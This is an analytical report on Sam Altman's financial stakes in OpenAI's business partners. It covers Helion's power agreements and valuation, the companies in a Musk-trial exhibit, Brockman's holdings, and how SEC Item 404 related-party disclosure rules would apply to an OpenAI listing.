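SoftBank agreed. Its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal personally, which surprised some of SoftBank's staff, according to Business Today.

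SoftBank was bargaining with Altman over OpenAI at the time, so it had a reason to please him whether or not it liked fusion. An innocent explanation is also possible, since a startup's chairman often asks investors for money and Son may simply have liked fusion.

Recusal inside OpenAI could not have dealt with this problem, because Altman was asking another company, SoftBank, for money. Any cost to OpenAI would have been hard to see. If OpenAI had sold SoftBank shares for 1% less than they were worth in return for its investment in Helion, SoftBank would have gained about $400 million, nearly as much as Helion's whole round. No one has reported such a concession. OpenAI could help rule one out by showing that its directors knew about Altman's request when they considered SoftBank's terms.

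### The proposal that OpenAI invest $500 million

Helion later fell behind on its promise to demonstrate a breakthrough and began to run low on cash. It hoped to raise $1 billion, and Altman proposed that OpenAI supply roughly half. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation.

Altman was probably still Helion's chairman when he made the proposal. He left its board in March 2026, and by mid-April Jin and Clark had reported that OpenAI refused the proposal.

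Some of the OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work. Others stayed out of a Slack channel that OpenAI had created to discuss the investment. They were "worried that what they said about the transaction might wind up in court", according to the Journal passage that the House Oversight Committee quoted in its letter.

That is a bad sign for a process in which directors decide without the chief executive and rely on frank, independent advice from staff. Those employees knew what Altman wanted, and some were afraid to write down what they thought. Altman stayed out of the formal decision, but that came too late to help them, because they had to assess his idea first.

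### Whether OpenAI has to buy Helion's power

On 23 March 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Helion were in advanced talks about a much larger power deal. OpenAI would initially receive 12.5% of Helion's output. The talks centred on 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035, where one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Altman testified that a second agreement with Helion dated from the same month. Business Today, summarising Jin and Clark, described an agreement that gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035. The companies therefore seem to have signed some kind of agreement.

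A right to buy is an option, which commits the seller to supply on agreed terms if the buyer chooses to buy. If Business Today's description is complete, OpenAI does not have to buy any electricity from Helion.

Helion may not be firmly committed either. The unnamed source for Axios described only the framework of an agreement, with many conditions still to meet, including the choice of a site. Helion's contract with Microsoft is stricter, because Helion must pay penalties if it fails to deliver, according to Scientific American. No public account of the OpenAI arrangement mentions a penalty, a price or a minimum purchase.

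Helion has also said much less about OpenAI than it did about Microsoft. Its list of announcements from February to June 2026 does not include an agreement with OpenAI. In June, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026) still described the two companies as starting to explore working together "at significant scale".

Most likely, OpenAI signed a real agreement that does not oblige it to buy power. The agreement may still have cost OpenAI something, such as a deposit or a fee to reserve the output. The contract would show whether it did.

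The quantities also make large purchases unlikely any time soon. Helion's other commitments are 50 megawatts for Microsoft and a 500-megawatt plant with the steelmaker Nucor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*. Together they total 0.55 gigawatts. Fifty gigawatts is more than seven times the capacity of Washington state's Grand Coulee Dam, which GeekWire identified as America's largest hydroelectric plant.

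Orion, the plant that Helion is building for Microsoft, should eventually produce 50 megawatts. Helion would need a hundred plants of that size to give OpenAI 5 gigawatts by 2030, or eight hundred if those 5 gigawatts were only 12.5% of Helion's output.

Helion does not expect to have even one fusion plant at full power before 2029 or 2030 (Neuhauser, 2026, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*), so the 2030 target looks out of reach.

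An agreement like this costs OpenAI little if it never has to pay, but it is also worth little to OpenAI if the power never arrives. Helion benefits much sooner, because it can already cite the agreement to investors. Energy startups often sign such contracts to help raise money for their plants, but in this case it means that Altman, as a shareholder, could gain from the agreement years before OpenAI does, or even if OpenAI never does.

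### Where Altman took part

Altman described his recusals in several ways at the trial. He said he was recused from related-party transactions and let the companies' boards decide (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He also said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself as appropriate (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Most precisely, he said recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

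Those are late stages of a deal. Before that, someone has to suggest it, persuade colleagues to consider it, assess it and negotiate the terms. The table summarizes testimony and news reports about Altman's part in each stage.

| Stage | 2024 power agreement | $500 million investment | March 2026 power arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Took part: asked the board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion | Took part: proposed that OpenAI invest | Not known |
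| Vouching | Took part, by his own testimony | Took part: pushed for the investment, according to the Journal | Not known |
| Assessing | Not known | Employees reviewed it; his part is not known | Not known |
| Negotiating | Stayed out, according to press reports in 2024 | Not known | Stayed out, according to one unnamed source |
| Approving | Stayed out, by his own testimony | Stayed out of the formal decision; OpenAI refused | Stayed out, by his general account of his recusals |
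| Signing | Did not sign, by his own testimony | Nothing to sign | Not known, but he testified that he did not know the details |
| Later use in fundraising | Not known, but he chaired Helion during its next round and invested in it | None, because OpenAI refused | Helion cited it to investors; his part is not known |

Altman seems to have followed his own definition of recusal in all three cases, since nothing public shows him approving a Helion deal for OpenAI. But he would have broken a stricter rule at least twice, because he proposed and vouched for both the 2022 plan and the $500 million investment.

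The evidence that Altman stayed out of the Helion negotiations is weaker than it looks. It comes from unnamed sources who said he had recused himself from the talks, but they may have meant "recused" in the sense he uses. His definition of recusal does not mention negotiation, and he took part in the talks with Reddit under what he called a "standard corporate recusal".

A rule that let Altman introduce Helion to OpenAI would be better than one that barred him from ever mentioning it, because he knew the company far better than anyone else at OpenAI and it might be a useful supplier one day. He would make the introduction in writing, state the size of his stake, and then hand the matter to someone who would ask other energy companies for offers. He would not vouch for Helion, and the directors could compare its offer with the others.

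Even that rule would be hard to enforce in a company where everyone knows what the chief executive owns. GeekWire noted that Altman was already working on OpenAI's energy supply while he chaired Helion. Employees who worked with him on energy could have guessed which supplier he favoured without being told.

### What the proposed price would have meant for Altman

Financial disclosures in the Musk trial listed Altman's Helion stake at $1.65 billion. That was about 31% of the company at its $5.4 billion valuation, which fits his testimony that he owned roughly a third.

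The sums below illustrate what that stake would be worth at later prices. They assume that:

- the disclosures used the January 2025 share price;
- each valuation includes the new money raised;
- Altman bought no shares in the later rounds;
- the new shares reduced everyone's percentage equally, which is called dilution;
- every share is worth the same, although later investors often get extra rights that make their shares more valuable.

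| Helion's price | Valuation | Altman's stake | Share of Helion that $500 million would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 round | $5.4 billion | $1.65 billion | 9.3% |
| June 2026 round | $15.5 billion | about $4.6 billion | 3.2% |
| Altman's proposal to OpenAI | $35 billion | about $10.4 billion | 1.4% |

Dilution makes little difference here. A $1 billion round at a $35 billion valuation would create new shares equal to 2.9% of the company and reduce Altman's holding from about 30.6% to 29.7%.

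On these assumptions, the proposal would have raised the paper value of his stake by almost $9 billion, about 17 times what OpenAI would have invested. He could not have sold a third of Helion at that price, but he could have tried to borrow more against his shares.

A higher price would have been worse for OpenAI but better for Altman. An honest belief that fusion would transform the energy supply could justify asking OpenAI to invest, but not the $35 billion valuation. Who suggested that figure matters a great deal, but no public account names the person.

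Other investors soon paid a much lower price per share. In June, Thrive Capital led a round that raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion. At that price, the shares that OpenAI would have bought for $500 million were worth about $221 million. The comparison is imperfect, because an investment by OpenAI might have persuaded others to accept a higher price. But if Helion's technology failed, that would only have delayed OpenAI's loss.

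### What the refusal shows about recusal

OpenAI's refusal to invest $500 million in Helion looks like a good decision. OpenAI would have paid more than twice the price others later paid, and Helion's timetable has since slipped. The refusal supports the defence's point that Altman cannot simply direct OpenAI's money.

The refusal is less reassuring about the earlier stages, because recusal did not stop Altman from asking for the money or make his employees comfortable enough to discuss the idea openly. If a proposal gets that far, the company has to rely on someone being willing to refuse the chief executive, who has a say in the career of anyone except an independent director.

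OpenAI turned down the investment in Helion but agreed to the power arrangement. It may have wanted a cheap option on a technology that could be very valuable if it worked. Or people who did not want to refuse Altman twice may have agreed to the version that cost less. The first explanation seems more likely if OpenAI paid nothing for the option and sought similar ones from other fusion companies. Axios reports that Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from one such company, Helion's rival Commonwealth Fusion Systems.

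Critics can accept that the refusal was a real check on Altman and still argue that the power arrangement made him richer. Whether the arrangement had that effect depends on why investors valued Helion so much more highly in June 2026 than in January 2025.

### What raised Helion's valuation

Helion's valuation rose by $10.1 billion between the two rounds, of which $465 million was the new investors' cash. The existing shares gained the remaining $9.6 billion or so. On the same assumptions as before, Altman's part of that gain was about $2.9 billion. If OpenAI's power arrangement accounted for a tenth of the gain, it made him about $290 million, or nearly $1.5 billion if it accounted for half.

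Without OpenAI's $500 million, Helion had cut its fundraising target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, but it raised nearly twice that target at a slightly higher valuation. The contract probably helped. Helion cited it in conversations with prospective investors, presumably because it expected them to care.

The Microsoft contract is a weaker explanation for the increase. Microsoft signed it in 2023, and Helion mentioned it when announcing the January 2025 round, so investors in that round had already taken it into account when they valued the company at $5.4 billion. It can explain part of the later rise only if investors became more confident that Helion would deliver. The same is true of the first OpenAI agreement, which also came before that round.

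Technical progress may have made them more confident. In its June announcement, Helion cited the construction of Orion and two results from Polaris, and did not mention OpenAI. Polaris had heated plasma to more than 150 million degrees Celsius and had become the first privately funded machine to run on deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen that fuse relatively easily.

But neither result shows that the machine can produce useful electricity. Helion once said that Polaris would demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. It now aims only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which means turning some fusion energy into electricity, even if the machine uses more than it produces. Helion said the term "net electricity" had caused confusion, but Neuhauser noted that the term is common and describes what every fusion developer is trying to achieve.

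Physicists have also raised more basic doubts. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, wrote in 2026 that a reactor like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Karl Lackner, a German plasma physicist, disputed Helion's assumption that the fuel's atomic nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. John Slough, whose research led to the company and who has since split with it, told Scientific American that Helion's plasma would become unstable too quickly.

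Helion replies that its pulses end before the plasma cools or most instabilities can grow, but it has published very little data that outsiders could use to check this. The public doubts make it harder to attribute the whole increase to technical success. They do not show that investors overpaid, because investors may have seen better evidence in private.

Two other influences had little to do with OpenAI's contract or Helion's machines. Mathur connected the June round to soaring demand for electricity from AI data centres, which would have made any promising power company more attractive. The lead investor, Thrive, has also invested heavily in OpenAI, and Business Today described it as closely associated with Altman. Thrive had its own reason to want a fair price, because it was spending its investors' money, and firms such as Lux Capital and Lightspeed joined the round. But a lead investor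 with no ties to Altman would have been a better test of Helion's worth.

Helion has continued to attract money since its timetable became less certain. It added $35 million to its funding round in September (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). In October the US Commerce Department planned to invest $175 million, its largest investment in a single fusion company (Stenlund, 2026, *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*). The money would support work on semiconductors and power modules and give the government a minority stake, but the award was not yet final (EconoTimes, 2026, *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding*). Helion can therefore offer investors more than its connection to OpenAI. However, some of its backers have ties to President Trump, so the government's interest is not a purely technical endorsement.

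Documents from the June round could separate these effects much better than public statements can. Offers that investors made before and after they learned of the March arrangement would show whether it changed the price. If the valuations of Commonwealth Fusion Systems and other rivals nearly tripled over the same period without a contract from OpenAI, the demand for power would explain most of Helion's rise.

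Thrive's financial forecast for Helion would be the most useful document. It should show how much revenue Thrive expected from OpenAI and how likely it thought that revenue was. If removing OpenAI from the forecast reduced Helion's valuation from $15.5 billion to $10 billion, for example, about $1.6 billion of the value of Altman's stake would come from a contract that he said he had not approved and did not know the details of.

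## Who gained from OpenAI's deals with other companies Altman backs

Helion makes up about two-thirds of the known value of Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners. But Jin and Clark made a broader claim in *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line*, that some of the companies in his portfolio had struck lucrative deals with OpenAI, "enriching Altman". That claim holds up much better for some companies than for others.

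### The nine companies in the court exhibit

On 12 May 2026 Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, with the market value of Altman's holding in each at 31 December 2025. The Star published the values for Helion, Stripe, Retro Biosciences and Cerebras, which add up to about $2.5 billion. It reported that Altman had sold his Reddit shares by then, and it named the other four companies without giving values.

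| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Main dealings with OpenAI | Who handled them for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | About $1.65 billion | Power agreements in 2024 and March 2026 | Altman says he was recused |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Has handled ChatGPT subscription payments since 2023 | Not known |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing research) | $258 million | Research partnership, public since 2025 | Not known |
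| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | Computing deal signed in December 2025 | Not known |
| Reddit (message boards) | None left | Content deal in May 2024 | Altman took part; he says the board was to approve the final terms |
| Software Applications (Mac software) | Not published | OpenAI bought the company in October 2025 | Two executives led the purchase; two board committees approved it |
| Humane (AI device) | Not published | Used OpenAI's models in a device it unveiled in 2023 | Not known |
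| Formation Bio (drug development) | Not published | Joint work on AI tools, announced in 2024 | Not known |
| Lattice (staff management software) | Not published | Not known | Not known |

OpenAI pays Stripe and Cerebras, so the worry is that it might pay them too much, while Humane was OpenAI's customer, so the worry there would be that OpenAI charged it too little. A connection with OpenAI doesn't guarantee Altman a profit. Humane stopped selling its device in 2025 and sold most of its assets to HP.

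The exhibit shows what each stake was worth on one day, not how much OpenAI added to its value. Stripe handles payments for so many companies that OpenAI's business probably had little effect on its valuation. But if OpenAI's business raised Stripe's value by even 1%, Altman gained about $6 million, roughly twice the value the exhibit gives for his whole Cerebras stake.

Retro is a much smaller company, so a partnership with OpenAI could matter far more to its investors. Fortune reported in 2024 that Altman had put $180 million into it. If he added nothing later, he had a paper gain of $78 million by the end of 2025. Wallstreetcn credits the association with OpenAI for Retro's rising valuation, but gives no prices from before and after the partnership. It is unclear whether either company paid the other. If OpenAI did not charge Retro for its researchers' work, OpenAI bore a cost that would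 not appear in any contract price.

### Reddit, where Altman joined the negotiations

Altman was more active in the Reddit deal than in any other listed deal where his role is known. He was also a major investor in Reddit at the time. Fortune reported that shortly before the company listed in March 2024, entities affiliated with him owned 8.7% of it, more than twice the stake of its co-founder Steve Huffman. Some of those entities were venture funds, so part of the 8.7% presumably belonged to other investors. On the first day of trading, Altman's holdings were worth more than $600 million.

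OpenAI and Reddit announced their deal two months later. GeekWire called it a $200 million data deal and reported Altman's testimony that it came out of mediation under threat of legal action. That background helps explain why the board wanted him involved, since he said he had the most context.

A negotiator's conflict of interest is especially risky in a legal settlement, because the price depends much more on how hard each side bargains than it does for something like office chairs, where a buyer can look up what others pay. Altman was bargaining for OpenAI with a company in which he owned a large stake.

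Suppose OpenAI could have made the deal for $150 million. Its owners would have borne the full extra $50 million, and holders of 8.7% of Reddit would have had a claim on about $4.4 million of it. The effect on Reddit's share price could have mattered more. A 5% rise on news of the deal would have added $30 million to a $600 million holding.

Altman's defenders can fairly say that OpenAI's directors almost certainly knew about his Reddit stake, because Reddit's filings for its listing had already made it public. The directors could have decided that his knowledge of the dispute was worth the risk, and used their power over the final terms to protect OpenAI. To do that, they would have needed an independent way to judge the price. Reddit's licences with other AI companies, such as Google, would have been a reasonable starting point, although those licences may not have settled a legal threat.

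Reddit is also one of the few cases in which outsiders could measure a deal's effect, because its shares trade every day. They could compare the change in Reddit's share price after the announcement with the change in the rest of the market, then check when Altman sold. He had sold all his Reddit shares by the end of 2025, but public accounts of the exhibit don't include the dates or prices. Without them, outsiders can't work out how much he made from the OpenAI deal, if anything.

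### Cerebras, a huge contract and a small stake

Cerebras makes dinner-plate-sized chips for *inference*, which means running a trained AI model. Cerebras (2026) valued the contract Molo asked about at more than $20 billion, over twice the $10 billion he mentioned, in the prospectus it gave investors before listing its shares in May. OpenAI agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of computing capacity and can add another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion.

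Reports of Altman's stake range from $3.2 million to about $30 million. They mostly describe the same shares on different dates. The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI* cites court filings showing that he owned roughly 89,000 shares in late 2025. The value of that holding rose quickly:

| Price | Per share | Altman's 89,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 funding round | just over $36 | $3.2 million |
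| Later private round | $89 | $7.9 million |
| Price at the listing, 13 May 2026 | $185 | $16.5 million |
| Close on the first day of trading | $311 | $27.7 million |

The exhibit's $3.2 million valuation matches the price in the 2025 funding round. OpenAI signed its contract with Cerebras on Christmas Eve, a week before the exhibit's valuation date, so the exhibit almost certainly leaves out any effect the contract had on Cerebras's value. If Altman kept his shares, he had gained about $24 million by the end of the first day of trading, or about 0.6% of the $4 billion fortune that Forbes estimated.

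The OpenAI contract was very important to Cerebras, which had abandoned an earlier attempt to list after investors worried about its dependence on one customer, G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Two customers from that country still supplied 86% of its revenue in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras stock jumps 68% from initial offering price* (2026). Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) put that year's revenue at nearly $510 million. The OpenAI contract was worth about 40 times as much and helped ease the concern that Cerebras relied on so few customers.

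Much of Altman's gain came later, though. On 4 May, Cerebras expected to sell shares for between $115 and $125. At the midpoint of $120, his shares were worth $10.7 million. They gained another $17 million over the next ten days. Investors had already known about the OpenAI contract for months, and other chipmakers' shares were soaring too, so general enthusiasm for AI chips probably explains much of that increase.

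Others gained far more than Altman. At Cerebras's listing price, the venture firm Benchmark held shares worth about $3.3 billion, and Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, held $1.9 billion worth. OpenAI also gained, because the contract included *warrants*, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. OpenAI can buy up to 33.4 million shares for a fraction of a cent each if it buys enough computing capacity. The Information valued the warrants likely to vest soon after the listing at roughly $1.8 billion, more than 100 times the value of Altman's shares.

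Warrants are a sensible protection for a customer whose order makes its supplier more valuable. They give OpenAI some of that added value, whoever else owns shares. All 33.4 million shares would have been worth about $6.2 billion at the listing price, or 31% of a $20 billion contract, though OpenAI might have to buy more capacity to earn them all. No public account of OpenAI's agreements with Helion mentions a similar protection.

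The warrants don't show whether OpenAI paid a fair price. The headline figure works out to about $27 million per megawatt, but that can't be compared with a rival's offer without knowing how much useful work each megawatt does. Cerebras says its systems are up to 15 times faster than leading alternatives on many tasks. Amazon's cloud business agreed to offer Cerebras chips to its customers, which suggests the chips appeal to buyers with no connection to Altman. On the evidence available, OpenAI had good reasons of its own to sign.

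Altman helped promote Cerebras's listing. In a promotional video, he called the company's chips "the world's best offering for high-speed inferencing to date", according to Oninvest's *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO* (2026). Companies often ask big customers for endorsements, and a higher share price would also benefit OpenAI through its warrants. But viewers would have wanted to know that Altman owned shares himself. His stake was too small for Cerebras to be required to list it in its SEC filings.

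### The talks in 2017

Years earlier, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit, its leaders considered buying or merging with the chipmaker Cerebras. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, testified that he owned Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI discussed buying it, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026).

Glitchwire's *What OpenAI saw in Cerebras* (2026) says that Brockman and Altman both invested in Cerebras in 2017, the year they pushed for a deal, and that neither told Musk, who was then a director of OpenAI and its main donor. Under cross-examination, Brockman said the overlap "wasn't something on my mind".

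Buying a company creates a more direct conflict of interest than buying its products, because every extra dollar the buyer pays goes to the shareholders. If Altman already owned all 89,000 shares, they were worth about $1.4 million at the $16 a share that one investor paid in 2018. OpenAI never bought Cerebras, so neither man made money from such a sale.

The silence still matters because it bears on Altman's claim that he fully disclosed his conflicts. Glitchwire is a weak source, and its account covers only what Musk knew, so the other directors might have known about the shares. The board's 2017 papers would show whether anyone recorded the two men's shares before discussing the purchase.

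Other people at OpenAI besides Altman and Brockman had an interest in Cerebras. The chipmaker's website also lists Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo among its early individual investors, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s cozy partner Cerebras is on track for a blockbuster IPO*. D'Angelo is still a director of OpenAI. If he still owned Cerebras shares in December 2025, he should have stayed out of the decision on the contract as well. OpenAI has not said publicly who approved the contract or whether D'Angelo took part.

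### What OpenAI disclosed about Software Applications

OpenAI was much more open about its October 2025 purchase of Software Applications, whose program Sky lets people control a Mac by typing instructions in ordinary language. At the end of its announcement, OpenAI (2025) disclosed that an investment fund associated with Altman had held a "passive investment" in the company. It also said that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and Fidji Simo, the head of applications, had led the purchase, and that the board's independent Transaction and Audit Committees had approved it.

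This disclosure is the best public evidence that the safeguards OpenAI promised in 2024 work in practice. Readers learned about the conflict on the day of the announcement rather than through a lawsuit, along with who ran the deal in Altman's place and which directors checked it. With almost no effort, OpenAI could publish a similar paragraph about every deal with a company he partly owns.

OpenAI disclosed neither the price nor the size of the fund's stake. Software Applications had raised $6.5 million from Altman, Figma chief executive Dylan Field and others, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Buys Mac AI Interface Builder Software Applications Incorporated*. Altman's share of that round therefore can't have been more than a few million dollars, but the return could still have been large. If the fund owned 5% and OpenAI paid $100 million, for example, the fund would have received $5 million.

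OpenAI also did not say whether it paid in cash or in its own shares. If it used shares, a fund associated with Altman may have received some of them. That would give him a small indirect interest in OpenAI besides the one he has through Y Combinator.

Turley and Simo both worked under Altman, so their leadership alone would not have made the decision independent. The committees' approval matters more, assuming they knew the price and the fund's share of it. It would also help to know who first suggested buying the company. "Passive" describes the fund's role at Software Applications, not Altman's role at OpenAI before Turley and Simo took over.

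### Stoke Space and Merge Labs

The exhibit covers only companies that had done business with OpenAI by the end of 2025, so it leaves out later deals and proposals that never became deals.

Altman's family office holds shares in Stoke Space, a rocket maker. Altman approached the company about working with OpenAI on data centres in space, GeekWire reported. No deal has become public, so there is no known contract from which he could have gained. Talks with OpenAI might still have helped Stoke attract investors, but there are no public reports that Stoke used them that way. The size of the family office's stake is unknown.

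In January 2026, OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a company Altman co-founded that is developing ways to connect brains and computers. This is a closer tie than a small shareholding, because a founder and director cares whether the company survives and has a legal duty to act in its interest, even if he owns few of its shares. OpenAI's usual defence, that Altman invested in a company long before it became a partner, does not work here because he helped start Merge while he was running OpenAI. The terms on which other investors joined the same round would be the important evidence of whether OpenAI overpaid. If those investors had no connection to Altman and paid the same price, it probably did not.

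### Brockman's stakes and who decides without Altman

When Altman recuses himself from a decision, Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, would be an obvious choice to make it, but he has invested in several of the same companies. He has stakes in Cerebras, Helion and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Lopatto also lists Stripe in *OpenAI’s president does “all the things,” except answer a question*.

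Brockman also owns part of Altman's family office. Altman gave him the stake in 2017, when it was worth $10 million, as part of Brockman's pay for working at OpenAI. Lopatto put the stake at 1%, which would value the whole office at $1 billion in 2017. That seems high for that stage of Altman's career, so the percentage may have changed since.

Musk's side learned of the arrangement when Altman mentioned it to Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office. Birchall warned Musk in an email that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam as a result of this arrangement", Khaleej Times reported. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. When a lawyer raised his loyalty to Altman in court, Brockman answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

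A share of the family office is more awkward than a share of one startup because it covers everything the office owns. If Altman has to recuse himself from a decision about Stoke because his family office invested in it, Brockman has a reason to recuse himself too. The same applies to any company the office invests in later, even if Brockman doesn't know about the investment.

But the amounts are small compared with Brockman's stake in OpenAI, which he agreed in court was worth close to $30 billion. Even if the family office owned everything in the exhibit, 1% of those holdings would be worth about $25 million, less than a thousandth of his OpenAI stake.

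Brockman's OpenAI shares also give him a strong reason to resist a bad deal. His $30 billion stake is about 3.5% of the company at a valuation of $850 billion, so if OpenAI overpaid Cerebras by $1 billion, he would lose about $35 million. Renbarger and Dotan (2026) calculated in *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving* that his Cerebras shares were worth $24 million at the first-day close. He would therefore lose from that deal unless it more than doubled the value of his Cerebras stake. Altman has no comparable holding in OpenAI.

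Personal loyalty is therefore a bigger concern than money. Brockman resigned within hours of the board firing Altman in 2023 and returned with him. Someone that close to Altman might hesitate to reject a company Altman recommended, even if they owned no shares in it. The independent directors are better placed to decide, as they did with Software Applications. But they can rely on Brockman's advice only if they know about both his investments and Altman's. They also need to know about any shares that D'Angelo or another director owns.

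### Whether there are more deals than chance would explain

On 24 June 2026 the Journal published a broader investigation of Altman's portfolio. Wallstreetcn, in a retelling openly hostile to Altman, reported that the Journal had identified more than 80 of his companies. At least ten companies in which he had invested heavily had made deals with OpenAI or were in talks with it.

The ten out of 80 could partly reflect how many companies Altman has invested in, which he estimates at more than 400. Someone with that many startups would own part of some of OpenAI's partners even if OpenAI chose them without knowing what he owned. The number would depend on how often similar startups do deals with OpenAI. The table gives the probability of ten or more deals at different rates, assuming Altman had 400 companies and each deal was independent of the others.

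| Share of similar startups with an OpenAI deal | Deals expected among 400 | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | less than 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 4 | about 1 in 125 |
| 2% | 8 | a little over 1 in 4 |
| 4% | 16 | about 19 in 20 |

Chance is a very poor explanation for the number of Altman-backed companies with OpenAI deals if one similar startup in 200 has such a deal, but if one in 25 does, the number is lower than expected. Nobody has published the true rate, and it depends heavily on what counts as a deal. Many businesses pay to use OpenAI's models, so counting ordinary customers would probably include much of Altman's portfolio. Contracts as large as the one with Cerebras are much rarer.

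The Journal's count may be too low or too high. Reporters could not see most of the portfolio, so they may have missed deals. They also had good reason to look hardest at companies with a known link to OpenAI, which would make the rate among the 80 higher than in the whole portfolio. The ten also include talks that may not have led to deals.

Even if OpenAI made far more deals with Altman's companies than chance would predict, the reason could be innocent. Altman likes to invest in energy, computing and biology, and OpenAI needs power and chips and wants to show that its models can help scientists. Many of his companies also came through Y Combinator, whose founders tend to know each other and buy each other's products. A fair comparison would use startups that Altman did not invest in, of the same age and from the same industries and Y Combinator classes. If his companies still got far more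 OpenAI deals than those startups, his influence would be a likely cause, though it might work through introductions rather than pressure.

The number of deals is a poor measure of how much Altman gained from them. By the exhibit's figures, Helion was worth about 41% of his estimated $4 billion fortune, Stripe 16%, Retro 6% and Cerebras less than 0.1%. OpenAI's business could transform Cerebras, but Altman owned very little of it. Stripe, where his stake was large, hardly needed OpenAI. Helion is the only company on the list known to have both a very large Altman stake and a strong need for a customer like OpenAI. Retro may be a smaller example, depending on how much the partnership impressed its investors.

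The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI paid any of the nine companies more than a fair market price. To find out, an investor would need to know what Altman owned when OpenAI signed each deal, what OpenAI paid, and the best offer it could have had from someone else. The public does not have all three facts for any of the companies.

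## What a stock listing would reveal and what it would leave hidden

Before OpenAI can sell shares to the public, Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires it to disclose its larger deals with businesses in which its leaders have a significant interest. OpenAI would probably have to disclose the Helion agreements, but it could probably leave out its deals with Reddit, Stripe and Cerebras because Altman owned less than a tenth of each company.

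### Which deals Item 404 covers

The eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, the government's online copy of the rule, sets three main conditions. OpenAI must describe a deal if:

- OpenAI took part in it, or currently proposes to;
- it involves more than $120,000;
- a *related person* has a direct or indirect material interest in it, roughly one important enough to matter to an investor.

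Related persons include OpenAI's directors and executive officers and their immediate families. Immediate family means spouses, parents, children, siblings, stepparents, stepchildren and in-laws, along with anyone else in the household except tenants and employees. Altman's husband, who made the Stoke Space investment according to Business Today, therefore counts. So does Altman's brother Jack, who co-founded Lattice, one of the nine companies in the court exhibit. Deloitte's *Related-Party Transactions* also lists anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of the company's voting shares, which includes Microsoft.

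An annual report covers only deals since the start of the last fiscal year. A registration statement such as the S-1 must also cover the two years before that, and SEC staff have confirmed in guidance that a company listing for the first time has to make these disclosures.

Postponing the listing changes which years of deals the S-1 would cover. Because OpenAI's fiscal year is the calendar year, an S-1 for a listing in autumn 2026 would have covered deals since January 2023. For a listing in the first half of 2027, the period would start in January 2024. That filing would leave out 2023, when Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund all year, but include the first three months of 2024, when he still owned it. The first Helion agreement and the Reddit deal both date from 2024, so they would stay within the period unless the listing were delayed to 2028. Even then, OpenAI might have to report them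 if they were still in effect.

For each deal, OpenAI must name the related person and explain that person's interest, including any ownership of the other company. It must also give the approximate dollar value of the deal and of the person's interest in it, ignoring profit or loss. Finally, it must disclose anything else about the deal that is material to investors.

The list does not specifically require OpenAI to disclose who first suggested a deal, what rival suppliers offered or how the deal affected the other company's valuation. If OpenAI bought $1 billion of electricity from Helion, it might value Altman's interest in the S-1 at about $300 million, his share of the payments. It would not have to mention the roughly $2.9 billion his shares seem to have gained on paper in Helion's June 2026 funding round.

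### The exclusion for stakes under 10%

OpenAI does not have to report a deal if Altman's only interest in it comes from owning less than 10% of the other company, sitting on its board, or both. The exclusion makes sense for ordinary overpayments. If OpenAI overpaid Stripe by $100 million, an owner of 0.7% of Stripe would have a claim on only about $700,000 of the excess.

But even a small percentage of a very valuable company can bring a shareholder a large gain. If Altman owned 9.9% of Helion, his shares would be worth about $1.5 billion at the June price, and OpenAI could still leave its power agreements with Helion out of the S-1. Yet OpenAI might have to report a $150,000 contract with a $2 million catering firm if he owned 11% of it, a stake worth $220,000.

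The table applies the exclusion to companies Altman has backed. It uses Stripe's $91.5 billion valuation from February 2025 and Cerebras's $8.1 billion valuation from its 2025 funding round.

| Company | Altman's estimated share | Would OpenAI have to report its dealings? |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | About 30% | Almost certainly |
| Retro Biosciences | Unknown, but at least 10% unless Retro was worth more than $2.58 billion | Probably, if the partnership involved more than $120,000 |
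| Merge Labs | Unknown; he co-founded it | Probably, if he owns at least 10% or helps run it |
| Reddit | Up to 8.7% shortly before it listed in March 2024; none by the end of 2025 | Probably not |
| Stripe | About 0.7% | Probably not |
| Cerebras | About 0.04% | Probably not |

The Helion estimate starts from the 30.6% stake implied by the court exhibit and adjusts for the new shares issued in June. Wallstreetcn put Altman's stake at $4.1 billion or more after that round, which would be at least 26%. Both percentages are far above the limit.

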